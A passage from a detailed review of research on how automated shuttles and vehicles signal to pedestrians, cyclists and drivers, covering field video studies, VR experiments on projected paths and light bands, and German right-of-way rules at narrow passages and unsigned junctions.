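Merat and colleagues say the most important message is that the vehicle has detected the person. Later papers repeat this, but the study's averages don't quite support it. Without markings, respondents rated messages about turning and stopping slightly higher than detection, and detection was among the top messages mainly in La Rochelle. The first four ratings are so close that their order means little. Respondents could also rate every message as important, but a real vehicle with five signals would be harder to understand.

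Pedestrians had reason to want a message confirming that the shuttle had detected them, because the shuttle had nothing to replace a driver's glance. But if a lamp comes on while twenty people are standing in front of a shuttle, none of them can tell whether the software has detected everyone or only some of them. A detection message is also less informative than an intent signal, because a vehicle may detect someone and still not yield.

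There was even less agreement about the form of the message. People in La Rochelle and Trikala preferred a sound to a light for signalling detection and setting off, while people in Lausanne preferred a light for detection. Respondents everywhere preferred lights for signalling a turn, probably because cars already have indicators. In general, respondents preferred lights and beeps to text and spoken words.

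The EU project interACT followed up on these answers in virtual reality. *How do we study pedestrian interaction with Automated Vehicles?* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports early results for projections on the ground, directed lamps and bands of LEDs. People started to cross sooner with these signals, and the type of signal made little difference. Yet participants said they preferred animations and symbols to static images. In another interACT experiment, people crossed in the same way whether the approaching car had an attentive driver, a distracted one or none, although they rated control and risk differently. Both results suggest caution about basing a signal's design on a survey of preferences.

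### What the cameras recorded

In *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users*, Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019) studied how people behaved around the shuttles. Cameras on one shuttle recorded almost 11 hours of video in La Rochelle in March 2015 and 12.5 hours in Trikala in early 2016. Coders noted an interaction whenever another road user entered the shuttle's path within about 5 metres, or changed course or stopped because of it. At the speeds in the video, the shuttle covered 5 metres in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds.

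They found 633 interactions, of which 516 fitted the final categories:

| What the other road user did | Trikala | La Rochelle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed alongside the shuttle | 85 | 140 | 225 |
| Crossed in front of it | 125 | 61 | 186 |
| Changed course | 36 | 27 | 63 |
| Stopped to let it pass | 22 | 15 | 37 |
| "Tested" it | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Of the 286 people left after excluding the five tests and those who only passed alongside, 186 (65 per cent) went in front of the shuttle. Many of them seem to have been claiming priority, in line with the survey, but the coders did not record whether the shuttle yielded, so these counts do not show how often it had to brake. The categories also excluded encounters in which a parked car blocked the shuttle or it stopped for no apparent reason, so the count misses some of the deadlocks and needless stops that matter most here.

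Street layout affected how people behaved around the shuttle. On narrow stretches, including a one-way bridge in La Rochelle, people were more likely to travel close beside it, and cyclists did this more than others. In Trikala, nine people stopped for the shuttle at a zebra crossing, where they should have had priority. Madigan and colleagues suspect that people were unsure whether the shuttle would obey the rules. Its exemption from the traffic lights probably added to the uncertainty.

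People rarely tested the shuttles deliberately. There was about one test for every hundred interactions, at a time when the shuttles were new to everybody. A teenage girl stuck out her leg, two middle-aged men jumped in front of the shuttle to see whether it would stop, and two boys ran back and forth ahead of it. In the fifth case, a man appeared to be communicating with the operator, so people could react to the person aboard as well as to the shuttle.

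The coders also judged 14 encounters to be near misses, nine of them in Trikala. That is one every hour and forty minutes of video (the paper gives one every three hours, which does not match its figures). Two happened at the same Trikala zebra crossing, where the shuttle did not seem to stop completely. The time to collision fell to between 0.67 and 1.82 seconds.

Such times are less alarming at the shuttles' speeds than they would be at 50 km/h. In the closest case, the shuttle was doing 3.34 m/s, or 12 km/h, with 2.2 metres to go. Braking at 2.5 m/s² would have stopped it in time if the braking had begun at once. After a delay of 0.3 seconds, the shuttle would have had to brake at about 4.6 m/s². At these low speeds, safety depends more on how fast the system reacts than on how hard it can brake.

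### When a shuttle stops for everything

A vehicle that stops for any obstacle should rarely hurt anyone outside it, especially at 10 km/h, when it has a ninth of the kinetic energy it would have at 30 km/h. The more likely problem is that other road users learn to take advantage of how readily it stops.

De Ceunynck, Pelssers and colleagues (2022), in *Interact or counteract?*, looked for this in Oslo, where two shuttles ran along the waterfront in 2019 with a safety steward aboard. The software slowed or stopped a shuttle if anything entered the safety zone around it or seemed about to, but could not make it swerve. Fixed cameras filmed five places between May and November, including a shared space with a 7 km/h speed limit.

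On the two shared-space stretches, the team saw about 200 meetings between a shuttle and pedestrians walking towards it. The pedestrians moved out of the way in more than 90 per cent of them, though often so late that the shuttle slowed or stopped in about 40 per cent. Across all five places and several thousand interactions, the coders marked only 21 as ignorant or aggressive. However, the operator reported one cyclist who rode close past the shuttle almost every day to make it stop. In interviews from the same project, Oslo cyclists admitted that they increasingly tended to ignore the shuttle, but the camera footage showed little sign of change over the season.

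People in the CityMobil2 survey said they had priority in an unmarked space, while people in Oslo mostly gave way. These results are compatible, because people can believe they have priority and still step aside, which is easy to do for a bus that cannot steer around them.

De Ceunynck and colleagues suggest that nobody learned to exploit the shuttles partly because the shuttles did not always give way. They failed to yield in 20 of 78 encounters at one pedestrian crossing and in 16 of 32 at another. When turning right, they cut in front of cyclists going straight on in 23 of 61 encounters. Human drivers failed to yield about as often at the two pedestrian crossings.

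This shows that stopping for obstacles and yielding are separate abilities. To avoid a collision, the software only has to brake for someone who is in its path or about to enter it. To yield, it must also stop for someone waiting at the kerb, which requires recognising a crossing, a person and an intention to cross. The Oslo data do not show why the shuttles failed, but a cautious clear zone would not make a shuttle stop for a pedestrian standing outside it. An external signal would help only if it truthfully indicated that the shuttle was not going to stop.

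### Hard stops and lost time

Pokorny and colleagues (2021), in *Video observation of encounters between the automated shuttles*, filmed the Oslo right turn a year later and identified 83 encounters in 220 hours of video. The shuttles now yielded to cyclists more often, but frequently with a hard stop, and according to De Ceunynck and colleagues none of these stops was necessary to prevent a crash. Sometimes the shuttle and the cyclist both stopped for each other. Sudden stops can throw standing passengers off balance and increase the risk that a vehicle behind hits the shuttle.

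Automated shuttles brake hard far more often in some places than in others. In *Evaluating Safety Performance of Automated Shuttles Through Hard Braking Analysis*, Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis counted every deceleration above 3 m/s² at ten European sites, including a later service in Trikala. They found 4,820 in 1,796 days of operation, or 2.7 a day. The daily average was below 0.1 in Linköping, Sweden, and above 15 in Klagenfurt, Austria. In their model, each extra 1 km/h of average speed was associated with 34 per cent more hard braking. The model does not account for the distance driven each day, and the data do not record what caused the braking, so braking for a cyclist who cuts in counts the same as braking for a false alarm.

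*Experimental Performance Assessment of an Automated Shuttle*, a 2025 comparison from Hamburg, measured a shuttle and an ordinary bus on nearly the same route through the small German town of Lauenburg. The shuttle needed 20 centimetres of free space on every side and stopped abruptly if even an overhanging twig intruded. Its ride was smoother than the bus's on average, but its sharpest jolts on the main-road stretches were worse.

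The bus was also about twice as fast as the shuttle. The shuttle was slower mostly because of its programmed speeds, which it followed closely, though its stops added to the difference. Developers who want to reduce delay therefore have to raise the speed as well as prevent needless stops, but a higher speed reduces the safety margin that made the near misses in Trikala and La Rochelle tolerable.

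Impatient drivers create a further risk. In 2022, two shuttles with a top speed of about 11 mph (18 km/h) ran in downtown Rochester, Minnesota. MnDOT, the state's transport department, commissioned a study after reports of drivers following aggressively and overtaking near crosswalks. US DOT's *Configure Automated Shuttle Speed and Signaling Systems to Improve Shuttle interactions* (2025) draws lessons from the study about reducing risky overtaking. A shuttle that has stopped for a pedestrian may hide that person from the driver behind, who may not know why it stopped and cannot see a signal on its front.

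### Bells and people who are facing away

A light also does not help someone who is walking ahead of the shuttle. In Oslo, the shuttle came up behind pedestrians in the shared space 53 times. They moved aside in 45 cases and did nothing in eight, and most seemed not to have noticed or heard the electric vehicle. In one of the near misses in La Rochelle, groups were strolling on the road near the cafés with their backs to the shuttle, and a woman with a pram took longer than the others to get out of the way.

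A bell or horn would reach these people, but neither the CityMobil2 video analysis nor the Oslo study reports how often one sounded or whether it worked. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) addresses this question for trams and other rail vehicles, which cannot swerve and need a long distance to stop. The experiment examined how people in a pedestrian zone reacted to warnings that they were in the way of an AV following a fixed track.

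A warning bell means that pedestrians should move, but most of them believe they have priority. People in La Rochelle and Trikala asked for a sound meaning that the shuttle had detected them, which they could reasonably take as permission to stay where they were. A shuttle with both sounds would need to make them very easy to tell apart.

### The missing comparison

CityMobil2 did not compare shuttles with and without external signals, so its evidence that signals are needed comes from what people said. Most respondents (82 per cent) had encountered a shuttle no more than five times, and they rated messages they had to imagine. Comparing La Rochelle with Trikala does not help, because the two cities differed in almost everything except the vehicle.

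A better trial would run the same shuttle on the same route and switch its signal on and off on alternate days. By a rough estimate, a four-in-five chance of detecting a signal that halved near misses would require enough video to capture about 47 near misses, on average, with the signal off. At the CityMobil2 rate, that would take some 78 hours of video with the signal off and another 78 with it on, in total nearly seven times what the project filmed.

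## Two signals tested in virtual shared spaces

Virtual reality makes it easy to run the comparison that CityMobil2 lacked, because one person can face the same approaching car several times in an hour while only the signal changes. Brill and colleagues noted in 2023 that hardly anyone had studied external signals in shared spaces, and most experiments on the subject are from that year or later.

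### A green figure and a projected zebra

Feng and colleagues built a virtual copy of the Marineterrein, a district of Amsterdam with narrow streets, slow traffic and no visible priority rule. Participants wore a headset and walked through a real room, and each step moved them the same distance in the virtual street. An AV approached them at a T-junction with no signal, with a green pedestrian figure on the windscreen, or with a green zebra crossing projected on the road. Everyone encountered all three versions and was told each time to cross at the last moment that felt safe.

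The team compared the versions with the Friedman test, which ranks each person's three results. The *p* value is the probability of differences at least this large if the signal has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

| Measure | Average: no signal / figure / zebra | Friedman test |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first looking at the AV to setting off | −0.13 s / −0.55 s / −0.02 s | χ² = 5.11, p = 0.078 |
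| Time from the start of the trial to setting off | 1.32 s / 1.26 s / 1.49 s | χ² = 4.54, p = 0.103 |
| Time taken to cross | Similar, with more slow crossers when the AV signalled | χ² = 1.93, p = 0.382 |
| Walking speed | 0.47 / 0.48 / 0.50 m/s | χ² = 3.37, p = 0.19 |
| Time spent looking at the AV | Less with either signal | χ² = 8.86, p = 0.012 |

The times in the first row are negative because many people set off before looking at the car. None of the four crossing measures differed significantly between the versions. The only significant difference was in the time spent looking at the AV.

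The abstract gives 53 participants and the text 54. The analysis seems to have covered 53, because the answers about which signal was better add up to 53 and the published test values for looking time fit 53 people but not 54. The zebra was more useful and understandable to 32 participants, and the other 21 chose the figure. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six.

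### The signal came on too late to matter

The AV started 30 metres from the pedestrian at 15 km/h, slowed to 10 km/h once it was 15 metres away, and switched on its signal at 5.6 metres. The paper doesn't say how long this took, but its speeds and distances imply that, for a pedestrian standing still, the AV begins to slow after 3.6 seconds and the signal appears after about 6.8. On average, people set off after 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, when the AV was still about 24 metres away and travelling at 15 km/h.

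The experiment therefore cannot show whether either signal affects the decision to cross, because nearly everyone had decided about five seconds before either signal appeared. At that moment the three versions of the car were identical, unless people could tell them apart in some other way. Even so, 28 people set off without having looked at the car in the trial with the pedestrian figure, compared with 17 in the trial without a signal and 18 in the trial with the zebra. Chance can thus produce a gap of about ten or eleven people here, so the *p* value of 0.078 in the first row does not suggest a real effect.

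Feng and colleagues suggest that the AV's slow speed mattered more than the signal, and that nobody faced a critical encounter because the car started so far away. The starting distance is the better explanation. Braking hadn't begun either, so it can't have guided the decision. A car 24 metres away at 15 km/h would arrive in 5.8 seconds, which is long enough to cross a 5-metre lane at an ordinary walking pace. But the participants walked at only about 0.5 metres per second and would have covered 2.9 metres in that time, so most of them were probably counting on the car to slow down.

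The researchers had explained beforehand what both signals meant, and the vehicle yielded every time. Participants weren't told that it always would, but they could learn this within a few trials. The setting favoured the signals because participants didn't have to work out their meaning, but it also weakened them because participants didn't need them.

Walking speed and crossing time are fairer tests, because people moving at 0.5 metres per second may well have already been in the road when the signal appeared. They walked 0.03 metres per second faster with the zebra than without a signal. If an individual's speeds in two trials are moderately correlated, the data are compatible with a change between zero and an increase of about 0.07 metres per second, which would still be small.

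The drop in looking time fits the same timing, since someone halfway across who sees a green figure may stop checking the car. The difference from no signal is only just significant for each signal (p = 0.048 for the figure and 0.036 for the zebra), and neither result remains significant after the usual correction for three comparisons. Less looking can mean that people understood the car sooner, or it can be a first step towards over-reliance, and the two can't be told apart when the vehicle always stops.

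The participants also rated their trust in the AV at 4.42 out of 7 and how safe the crossing felt at 5.09 out of 7. They answered these questions once, after the session, so the scores can't be used to compare the signals. Feng and colleagues describe this level of trust as moderate in their results and high in their discussion.

### A second pedestrian

*Does Another Pedestrian Matter?* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller analysis, describing 18 trials per person on two streets, with two styles of braking. In six of the trials, two participants stood 4 metres apart in the same virtual street and could see each other. The participants' ages and questionnaire scores match those in the 2023 paper to the second decimal, so the 2024 paper almost certainly covers the same people rather than providing independent confirmation.

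People again spent less time looking at the AV when it signalled, and again the signals didn't change how soon people set off after first seeing it. With the gentler of the two braking styles, the signal would have appeared even later, after about 9.3 seconds for someone standing still.

The statistical model is also a problem because it controls for how far away the AV was when the pedestrian set off. The car always started from the same distance on the same schedule, so that distance is little more than another measure of waiting time. Controlling for it leaves hardly any variation in waiting for a signal to explain.

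In the two-person trials, the pedestrian farther from the AV waited about 0.21 seconds longer for each additional metre between the two pedestrians when they set off. That pedestrian also looked longer at the other before crossing, for 0.18 seconds on average compared with 0.06 for the one nearer the AV. These glances are short, but they suggest that people in a shared space take cues from each other as well as from the vehicle.

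### Showing a signal only when it is needed

An AV would have to signal from at least 24 metres away to influence a decision that people make at that distance. From that far away, its software may not be able to determine who is going to cross or whether the AV will have to yield. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested one way of choosing when to signal. In virtual reality, 32 people crossed a two-lane road in front of an AV approaching at 25 km/h.

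Their system works in three steps:

1. From the speeds and distances of the AV and the pedestrian, it estimates whether each is heading to go first or to wait. The team trained this step on 275 real encounters at urban junctions without traffic lights.
2. It turns the two estimates into a score between 0 and 1. The score is high when one party is set to go and the other to wait, and low when both are set to do the same thing.
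3. If both lean the same way and the score is below 0.9, the AV displays WALK or DON'T WALK. Otherwise it displays nothing.

In the terms of the toy game, the system looks for the two cells in which both go or both wait. The team compared this selective display with a conventional one that came on at 25 metres and with no display. With no display, people set off 6.90 seconds after first looking at a yielding AV. This fell to 5.44 seconds with the conventional display and 4.79 seconds with the selective one. A signal that comes on before people decide can therefore lead them to decide sooner.

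When the AV did not yield, the selective system came on in only 17 of 32 trials. In both situations, people said they paid less attention to their surroundings with the conventional display, and this effect mostly disappeared with the selective one. *See What I See* (2026) addresses the same concern with a projection that points pedestrians towards other hazards and uses colour to show the degree of risk. It was tested with 20 people in virtual reality.

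In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the AV's messages were instructions, and it displayed WALK while a human-driven car was coming in the other lane. The prediction would also be harder in a plaza, because the training data come from junctions, where the paths of a car and a pedestrian cross at a fairly predictable point.

### Why stop-or-go suits a crossing better than a plaza

At a marked crossing, everyone knows where the vehicle would stop and for whom, because the car follows a lane and the pedestrian is waiting at the edge or already on the stripes. The only uncertainty is whether the car will stop, and a light with two states is enough to show that.

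An open plaza has no line marking where two paths will cross, and the crossing point isn't set until both people have chosen a direction. Suppose an AV approaches a woman walking across its path 8 metres ahead and a man strolling towards it 15 metres ahead. It slows for the woman and lights up to show that it is yielding. The man thinks the light is meant for him and keeps walking, but the AV is yielding only to the woman and speeds up again once she has passed.

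Yielding in a plaza is also a matter of degree. On the Sydney campus, about five times as many people changed their path for the vehicle as stopped for it. A driver may slow slightly or shift half a metre to one side, and a stop-or-go light cannot show either. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 97 per cent of the designs were about whether the vehicle would yield, and proposes drawing the vehicle's intended path on the ground instead.

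### PaveFlow

Their design, PaveFlow, projects the route that the vehicle's navigation software has planned onto the pavement as a cyan strip. The strip covers up to three seconds of travel and changes as the plan changes. At 10 km/h, the top speed in the experiment, it extends up to 8.3 metres ahead. A pedestrian needs about 1.7 seconds to walk across a 2-metre-wide strip, so someone who starts crossing at the far end has a little over a second to spare.

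Unlike a yield signal, the strip means the same thing to everyone who can see it, and each person can compare it with their own route. The woman in the example would see it end in front of her, and the man would see it grow towards him again.

Eighteen people aged 18 to 34, 16 of them women, tried PaveFlow in a virtual copy of a shared space on the Sydney campus. They walked to targets in an area of 11 by 13 metres while small AVs moved around them. Each person spent about three minutes in each of three conditions, in random order: several AVs without projections, several AVs with them, and one AV with a projection. They answered questionnaires after each round.

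| Questionnaire measure | Several AVs, with paths compared with none | With paths, several AVs compared with one |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | Higher with paths (F = 18.1, p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.116) |
| Trust | Higher with paths (F = 17.7, p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.097) |
| Mental workload | Lower with paths (F = 6.3, p = 0.023) | Lower with one AV (p = 0.009) |
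| Practical usefulness | Higher with paths (F = 15.1, p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.146) |
| Enjoyment | Higher with paths (F = 7.7, p = 0.013) | No significant difference (p = 0.649) |

The paper reports its F values with 1 and 18 degrees of freedom, but 18 people who each try two conditions should give 1 and 17. This is probably only a misprint, since using 17 degrees of freedom reproduces the published *p* value for workload, while using 18 gives 0.022.

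Participants' opinions of the projections were consistently favourable. Yue and colleagues do not report data on collisions, near misses, walking speeds or waiting times, although the headsets could have recorded where everybody walked. People who try a new design and then answer questions about it also tend to rate it favourably. The experiment did not compare the projections with another signal, such as a light band, so it cannot show whether the path itself made the difference.

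People found several AVs with projections more tiring than one, and the team take this as a limit on how far the design scales. But several vehicles are tiring anyway, and no condition had a single AV without a projection. The experiment therefore also cannot separate the effort of reading several strips from the effort of avoiding several vehicles.

The interviews do point to the strips. With several AVs present, seven participants had trouble noticing when one was slowing or stopping, and nine said their trust dropped when vehicles changed what they were doing. The likely reason is that a strip covering the next three seconds gets shorter as the vehicle slows, which is hard to notice among several strips. Six participants asked for a sound when a vehicle stops, and eight for information about its speed.

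The team suggest delaying or smoothing the projection in crowded places, so that the strips change less often. But with a delay of half a second, an AV at 10 km/h moves 1.4 metres before the strip shows its new plan.

### Who owns the strip

PaveFlow's designers wanted pedestrians to see where the AV was heading and decide for themselves whether to let it through, rather than have the AV yield every time. Eight participants thought pedestrians should have priority in a shared space and felt that the strips invaded that space. Six thought that neither side had absolute priority, and some of them enjoyed letting the AV pass as a generous act.

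Some people therefore found the projection helpful, while others saw it as the vehicle claiming the space. A cyan strip that moves with the vehicle looks somewhat like the marked lane that led most people in the CityMobil2 survey to give the shuttle priority. If people treat the strip as a lane, PaveFlow would give the AV priority over eight metres of ground at a time. The experiment could have tested this by comparing who gave way with and without the strips.

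A projection that ends in front of the pedestrian, like the zebra crossing at the Marineterrein, instead signals that the pedestrian may go first. It has the disadvantages of any stop-or-go signal, but people are unlikely to resent it.

### Daylight, rain and overlapping paths

Yue and colleagues say that bright daylight, bad weather, glare and uneven ground make projections hard to see in practice. Their virtual scene had none of these conditions, and the software had no processing delay.

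Daylight is the hardest of them, and shared spaces are busiest in the daytime. A PaveFlow strip 8.3 metres long and 2 metres wide covers about 17 square metres. Direct sun puts some 100,000 lux on the ground, and an overcast sky about 10,000. By a rough calculation, making the strip just 10 per cent brighter than the pavement around it would take about 170,000 lumens in sunshine and 17,000 under cloud. A car headlamp produces one or two thousand. At night, under street lamps of perhaps 15 lux, the light of one headlamp would make the strip several times brighter than its surroundings.

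Wet paving reflects much of the light in one direction, like a mirror, so that light reaches only the people standing there. Cobbles break up the edges of the strip of light. In a crowd, the light falls on the legs of the people in front, which hides the strip from those behind them.

The strips can overlap even in perfect visibility. If two AVs' routes cross, their strips cross on the pavement, and a pedestrian has to work out which strip belongs to which vehicle and which vehicle will go first. PaveFlow's strips are all the same colour, which makes them harder to tell apart. The AVs could share their plans and show only the agreed result, but cyclists and human drivers have no strips and take no part in the agreement.

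### The same path seen through glasses

*Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (Wilbrink and Oehl, 2026) avoided most of these problems by showing the path in augmented-reality glasses, which add graphics to what the wearer sees. Each pedestrian sees only the path of the AV that matters to them, so paths don't overlap, and the graphics don't have to be brighter than sunlight. The study simulated the glasses in a virtual-reality headset.

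Forty people stood at the edge of a virtual shared space with a 20 km/h speed limit and priority for traffic from the right. Three vehicles came from each side, an AV followed by two human-driven cars. Sometimes both AVs yielded, sometimes only one did, and sometimes neither. The AVs had no signal, a light band around the body that pulsed when they were yielding, a path visible in the participants' glasses, or both. When an AV began to brake, its path grew shorter and a white line marked where it would stop. Participants in the PaveFlow study had wanted such a sign.

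When both AVs yielded, the results were:

| Signal | Time until the person chose to cross | Perceived safety (1 to 7) | Mental workload (0 to 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 s | 4.40 | 9.53 |
| Light band | 12.7 s | 5.25 | 7.23 |
| Path in glasses | 11.5 s | 6.05 | 4.63 |
| Both | 11.5 s | 6.48 | 4.38 |

The difference in crossing times between signal and no signal is highly significant (p < 0.001), unlike any difference in the Marineterrein crossing data. Timing probably explains much of this contrast with Marineterrein. The AVs started 60 metres away at 20 km/h and braked gently from 20 metres. From those figures, they would have begun to brake after about 7.2 seconds and stopped after about 12.7. The signal changed when the braking began, while nearly everyone was still waiting. People set off just over a second after the AVs had stopped when there was no signal, and about a second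 before the AVs stopped with the path.

Two people began crossing before the AVs had started to yield, and the team removed them from the data. That is reasonable in a study of how people respond to yielding, but it excluded behaviour that was normal at the Marineterrein. The pedestrians in Braunschweig also had to watch two columns of faster vehicles, which gave them more reason to wait for help.

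Participants crossed by pressing a button and taking one step forward, so the times show willingness to cross, not completed crossings. This may make a signal look better than it would on a street. The time comparison also covers only trials in which both AVs yielded. When one or both AVs drove on, people with either version of the path still reported less workload than people without a signal, but the light band no longer helped. A pedestrian can't tell from a pulsing band on one side whether the vehicle on the other side will stop.

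Wilbrink and Oehl recommend keeping the light band for people without glasses, since few people wear them and using glasses alone would leave everyone else out. However, people without glasses were the group the band helped least when the situation was complicated.

### Borrowed gestures and reversed meanings

Other designers have started from what human drivers do. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles Drive into Shared Spaces*, asked 31 people, mostly familiar with shared spaces, how drivers there should communicate. Both drivers and pedestrians put hand gestures, nods and eye contact first, well above the vehicle's movement. But drivers in the Leeds car park had rarely used hand gestures. When asked about communication, people seem to think of gestures and leave out the motion cues they follow without noticing.

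The survey also found that drivers would use the horn as a warning, while pedestrians expected eye contact and a change in the car's movement. Cyclists, who have less time to study a face, ranked the turn signal first overall. The resulting design has a waving hand and a thumbs-up on the windscreen, a light bar along the side for cyclists, and a brake light projected on the ground. Li and colleagues did not test it with an AV. Like any yield signal, a waving hand would be ambiguous in a plaza, because everyone in front of the windscreen could think it was meant for them.

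Adding messages may not help much either. Hoggenmueller, Tomitsch and Worrall (2024), in *Designing Interactions with Shared AVs in Complex Urban Mobility Scenarios*, fitted a real AV pod with a U-shaped strip of 145 LEDs around the front window. The strip was meant to show the pod's status, its intentions and whether it had noticed someone, and to help riders find the pod they had booked. Fourteen people watched a 360-degree video of a pick-up staged on a campus avenue. They filtered out all but the messages they considered critical, and their trust in the pod also depended on its manoeuvre and its distance from them.

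A signal can even convey the opposite of what its designers intended. *From Passersby to Placemaking* (Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues, 2026) tested signals designed to help AVs fit the atmosphere of a pedestrian street. Each design added one of three effects to a cyan light band that pulses when the vehicle is going to stop: the whole body glowed, waves of light spread over the ground around it, or the paving tiles lit up as the vehicle rolled over them. Twenty-five people watched each version in a 360-degree video of a Sydney campus street, in which the AV always stopped about 2 metres away.

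Twelve participants liked the tiles best. The test value calculated from the published average ranks is much smaller than the one in the paper. The tiles' lead over the plain band probably still holds up, but their lead over the waves probably doesn't. Several participants thought the lit tiles showed the AV's planned path, but the tiles lit up only under the vehicle. A pedestrian who made that mistake on a real street would think the dark paving ahead of the AV was safe.

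The glow did worst. Although Wang and colleagues had explained the light band to all 25 participants three days before the session, one day before it, and on arrival, eight took the glow as a request to get out of the vehicle's way. Some compared it to an emergency vehicle, and one read it as a polite "Excuse me, please move". Participants rated the glowing vehicle less safe than the one with the plain light band, although it behaved the same way and stopped every time.

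## Narrow passages and four-way deadlocks with human drivers

When two cars meet where only one fits, one has to stop, and traffic rules usually determine which. In a few places, however, the rules require every driver to wait for another. Researchers have tested AVs in two such places, a road narrowed on both sides and an unsigned junction where each vehicle must give way to another. Most of this work comes from Germany, so the details of German traffic law matter.

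### A road narrowed on both sides

Section 6 of Germany's road traffic regulations, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (StVO, 2013), requires anyone passing an obstacle, such as a parked van, to let oncoming vehicles through. If a second van is parked across from the first, both drivers have an obstacle on their own side, and each must let the other through. Like the two players in the toy game, they have no rule that determines who goes first.

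Section 11 of the StVO can resolve these standoffs because it requires drivers with priority to give it up when the situation calls for it. Others may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with the driver giving way. A wave is usually enough between two people, but the StVO doesn't specify whether a display on an AV would be.

Imbsweiler (2019) observed drivers in Karlsruhe and then ran one experiment on a narrow passage and another on a T-junction for his doctoral thesis on deadlocks in towns, *Kooperation im Straßenverkehr in innerstädtischen Pattsituationen*. He found that drivers have explicit signs for giving way but none for going first. Designers can therefore model an AV's yield signal on a human gesture, but they have no gesture to copy for a signal that the AV is about to go.

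Narrow passages don't seem to be especially dangerous. *The Matter of How and When* (Rettenmaier and Bengler, 2021) cites a German rate of 7.6 accidents per million kilometres where the road itself is built narrow. Rettenmaier and Bengler consider this safe, but they give no rate for ordinary streets. They found no real traffic data to support simulations in which double-parked vehicles cause more accidents. They think a signal at a narrow passage should save time without reducing safety.

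### An arrow on the front of the car

Rettenmaier, Albers and Bengler (2020) ran an often-cited test of such a signal in *After you?!*. They drafted several displays and chose one after surveying 29 people. Another 43 people then drove up to narrow passages in a simulator as an AV came the other way. One group met AVs with the display, and the other met AVs with no explicit signal.

The display on the front of the AV showed two lines for the edges of the road and a moving arrow for the direction that should go first. The arrow was green when the AV yielded and orange when it went first. Drivers in the display group got through significantly faster and crashed less often. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two and guess which the researchers preferred.

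An AV can also show its intention by where it drives. Rettenmaier and Bengler tested this with the same display and a new group of 31 drivers. In some encounters the AV moved one metre towards the edge of the road to yield, or one metre towards the centre to go first. In others it only slowed down or kept its speed. Each driver met every combination of display and sideways movement three times.

Drivers took longest to pass when the AV used neither cue. They passed faster when it moved sideways, faster still when it used the display, and fastest when it did both. Decision times followed the same order, but adding the movement to the display did not shorten them significantly. Few drivers crashed, and none did when the AV moved sideways, with or without the display. So the display mostly saved time, and the evidence that the movement prevents crashes is at least as strong as the evidence that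 the display does.

The likely reason is that a car coming straight at a driver looks almost the same whether it is slowing or not. A sideways shift is easier to see, but the AV needed ten metres to complete it, which took 1.2 seconds at 30 km/h, whereas the arrow appeared at once.

Even the arrow came too late for many drivers. The AV signalled when the driver was about 1.3 seconds from the last point where gentle braking would still be enough. In 122 of the 248 approaches in the third round, the driver had already braked when the signal appeared. Rettenmaier and Bengler recommend signalling earlier.

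Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues (2023) tested this on a track in *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle*. Twenty-four people drove their own cars towards a gap between parked cars while another car, its driver hidden in a seat costume, approached from the other side, usually at 10 to 12 km/h. A panel on its grille showed a growing white bar when the car was going to keep moving, a shrinking one when it was going to slow, or nothing. The cues affected whether people went or waited. However, the hidden driver also drove assertively with the growing bar and defensively with the shrinking one, so people may have been responding to the car's movement rather than the panel.

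### When the arrow changes

Both Munich simulator experiments ended with a failure. In *After you?!*, the AV first yielded and then went ahead. Drivers who had experienced this took longer to pass, accepted the AV less and found the signal less useful. Rettenmaier and Bengler report a crash rate of 95.24 per cent in that failure. This matches 20 crashes among 21 drivers, so probably only one of the two groups faced the failure.

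In their own version, the obstacle was only on the AV's side, so the human driver had priority under section 6. Fifty metres from the gap, the AV showed the green arrow and moved to the edge of the road. At 30 metres it stopped recognising the oncoming car, switched to the orange arrow, moved back and drove on. Every driver noticed this, but 15 of the 31 crashed.

If the AV slowed as it did in the ordinary encounters, the green arrow was on for about 3.8 seconds. Drivers in the study needed about 1.3 seconds to respond to a signal, so most could have been accelerating for more than two seconds by the time the arrow turned orange.

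Rettenmaier and Bengler credit the lower crash rate to the display, which showed the change of plan. They may be right, but the two experiments had different participants, and this time the AV changed its position as well as its arrow. The simulated AV also never reacted to the driver after signalling, and the researchers warn against treating the crash rates as real-world rates. A working AV would brake for a car in the gap, but not if it had lost track of the car, as this one had.

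### Three cars that each wait for another

The junction is harder to follow because it involves more than two vehicles. Imagine four roads meeting without signs or traffic lights. A human driver arrives from the south, a second car from the east and an AV from the north, and all three want to turn left. Nobody comes from the west. This is the case that a group at Ulm University built in virtual reality, and it works out as follows:

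| Vehicle | Has to wait for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Driver from the south | Car from the east | It comes from the right, and section 8 gives priority to the right |
| Car from the east | AV from the north | It also comes from the right (section 8) |
| AV from the north | Driver from the south | A turning vehicle must let oncoming traffic through (section 9, paragraph 3) |

Each vehicle waits for another, and none may go. The last row is weaker than it appears, however, because paragraph 4 of section 9 deals with two oncoming vehicles that both want to turn left. They must turn in front of each other, so that their paths don't cross, unless the traffic or the layout forces them to pass each other first.

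On a plain reading, then, the AV doesn't have to wait for the driver from the south. It has nobody on its right, so it can turn first, followed by the car from the east and then the one from the south. The rules produce a real deadlock if a fourth car arrives from the west, because every car then has another on its right. They may also produce one at a junction where the layout prevents cars from turning in front of each other.

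The Ulm researchers cite paragraph 3 but not paragraph 4. Before their first experiment, they also reminded the participants that oncoming traffic has priority over a turning car. The participants wearing the headsets therefore faced a deadlock, regardless of how a court might rule.

The table also shows why yielding by the AV may not help. If the AV lets the driver from the south go first, that driver still has to wait for the car from the east, which has priority. If the AV goes first instead, the ordinary rules settle the rest of the order.

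### What the Ulm drivers did, and what they said

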